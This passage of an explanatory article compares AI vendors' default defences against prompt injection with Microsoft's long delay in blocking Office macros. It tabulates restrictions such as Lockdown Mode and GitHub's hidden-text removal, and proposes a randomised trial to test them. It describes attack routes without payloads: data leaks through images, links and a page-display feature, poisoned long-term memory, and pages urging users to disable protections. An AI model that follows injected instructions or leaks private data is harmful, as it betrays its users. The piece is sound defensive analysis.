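Microsoft could change the default for Office by itself, but no single company can change it for every AI assistant. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others each set their own defaults, and other developers build agents on their models.

Even one company can struggle to keep its defaults consistent. Johann Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that more than 80 products are called "Copilot". He found that the list of outside sites from which Copilot could load material varied with the page hosting Copilot, and was often too permissive.

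The table shows the main restrictions that Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub described in 2025 and 2026.

| Product | Restriction | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Blocks known ways of leaking data, such as certain images and links | Yes |
| Copilot in Outlook | The user must approve and send each draft | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Limits which files the assistant may use | No, an administrator sets this up |
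| ChatGPT Atlas | Asks before purchases and emails | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts | No |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | No |
| GitHub's connector | Removes hidden text | Yes |
| GitHub's connector | Blocks passwords and keys from leaking into public repositories | Yes |
| GitHub's connector | Lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories from people who can't change the code | No |
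| GitHub's agentic workflows | Hide text from authors below the "approved" level | Yes in public repositories, no in private ones |

Most of the default restrictions limit what can leave the system or require the user to confirm an action. Only the last one blocks text because of who wrote it. Rehberger thinks how data leaves Copilot is the only part anyone can realistically control, because Copilot has to read both private data and strangers' text.

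Blocking known routes, like any blocklist, misses new ones. Microsoft says it also tries to block variants of each reported leak, but in October 2025 Rehberger reported a new route, through a feature that displays web pages inside Copilot. Microsoft finished fixing it in March 2026.

Rehberger recommends another rule, which he says Google and ChatGPT already use. The assistant can open a web address without asking the user only if the address is already in a public search index. An address that an attacker has just built from someone's private data won't be in the index. He says this doesn't stop every leak but makes large ones harder.

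OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the strictest setting in the table. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It turns off Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no request reaches an attacker's server. A stored page can still contain an injection, and the model may follow it, but the injection has fewer ways to send data out.

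In Lockdown Mode, administrators can choose which apps to allow, and which actions within an app. A company could let an assistant read its calendar but not send invitations. Administrators of Microsoft Copilot can mark sensitive files and stop it from summarising them. These controls limit what an injection can steal, but they don't restrict whose instructions the model follows.

Some defaults add risk. Microsoft turned on long-term memory by default for companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, and as of April 2026 its documentation said that the audit log did not record changes to memory. A company would therefore find it hard to tell when a poisoned memory was added. Rehberger calls the combination of default memory and missing logs indefensible.

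A security specialist told Fortune (2025) that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted, while agent browsers let a page's content influence what the browser does. Logged-out mode restores some of the separation between a page's content and the browser's actions, but only for people who choose it.

### Why the macro default took 27 years

The Concept macro virus began to circulate in July 1995, but Microsoft did not begin the lasting rollout of its macro block until July 2022. For most of those 27 years, macros could already be separated from the rest of a document, and most people had no use for them. But Microsoft had a commercial reason to leave them on.

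Ducklin, who writes for the security company Sophos, says the industry spent years asking Microsoft for a way to install Office without macros. In his account, which he admits is simplified, Microsoft replied that reviewers and customers judge software by what it does "out of the box". If macros were missing at first, Microsoft argued, people would think Office was a cheap product that lacked them, and competitors would benefit.

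AI vendors probably have a stronger reason to hesitate. Macros were one feature of Office, whereas reading outside material and acting on it is what makes an agent worth buying. The text/plain post compares the vendors to the United States in the late 1950s, which built a thousand missiles because it greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Each AI company fears that a less cautious rival will win the market. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which may be a fair estimate of their risk but is also the answer that does the least harm to OpenAI's business.

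AI vendors have still been much faster to offer an optional restriction than Microsoft was. Office gained its optional block on macros from outside a company in 2016, more than 20 years after Concept, and the block became the default six years later. Lockdown Mode arrived less than three and a half years after the public learned of prompt injection.

The 27 years also somewhat overstate Microsoft's delay, because macro malware almost disappeared for a few years around 2010 and Microsoft had less reason to act. AI vendors can change a hosted assistant for every customer at once, whereas the slowest Office customers waited almost six months after the main rollout began.

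Even a strict default would not end the attacks, since criminals turned to other file types after the macro block. An attacker facing an agent that ignores strangers' commands could still plant a false bank account number, take over a trusted contributor's account or persuade the user to lift the restriction. Ducklin predicted in February 2022 that criminals would invent "security conscious" reasons for opening documents unsafely. An attacker could similarly create a web page that tells people their assistant must leave Lockdown Mode to display it. Attackers could also exploit flaws in the restrictions, and OpenAI has already had to patch one in Lockdown Mode, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

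### How to tell whether a default worked

The best measure of whether blocking works would be the number of successful attacks per million sessions. Attempts are easier to count, and Microsoft already finds real ones through its Defender security products. But blocking by default could prevent most of the harm even if attackers tried as often as before.

The vendor could introduce the default to a randomly chosen half of its customers first. For six months it would count every confirmed theft, unauthorised message and fraudulent payment in both halves, whatever method the attacker used. This would avoid two weaknesses of Proofpoint's macro figures, which had no earlier baseline and counted campaigns instead of victims.

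The test would need enough incidents to show whether the default helped. Suppose the half without the default has 40 and the half with it has 20. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the true rate with the default is between 29 and 86 percent of the rate without it, so the default almost certainly helped. With 4 incidents and 2, the range is 9 to 273 percent, and the default might even have made things worse. If real attacks stay that rare, the vendor could send harmless test injections to customers who agree to receive them.

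Attackers might also notice which customers lack the default and concentrate on them, which would make the default look more effective than it is. The vendor should therefore check that the total across both halves also falls, compared with at least a year of earlier data. It should report how many legitimate tasks the default blocks and how many customers switch it off.

If all confirmed harm fell by half and stayed down for a year after every customer had the default, that would be good evidence that it worked, provided that most customers kept it on. If thefts through injected emails fell by two thirds but other attacks on the same customers rose by as much, the default would have reduced one kind of attack without making those customers safer.
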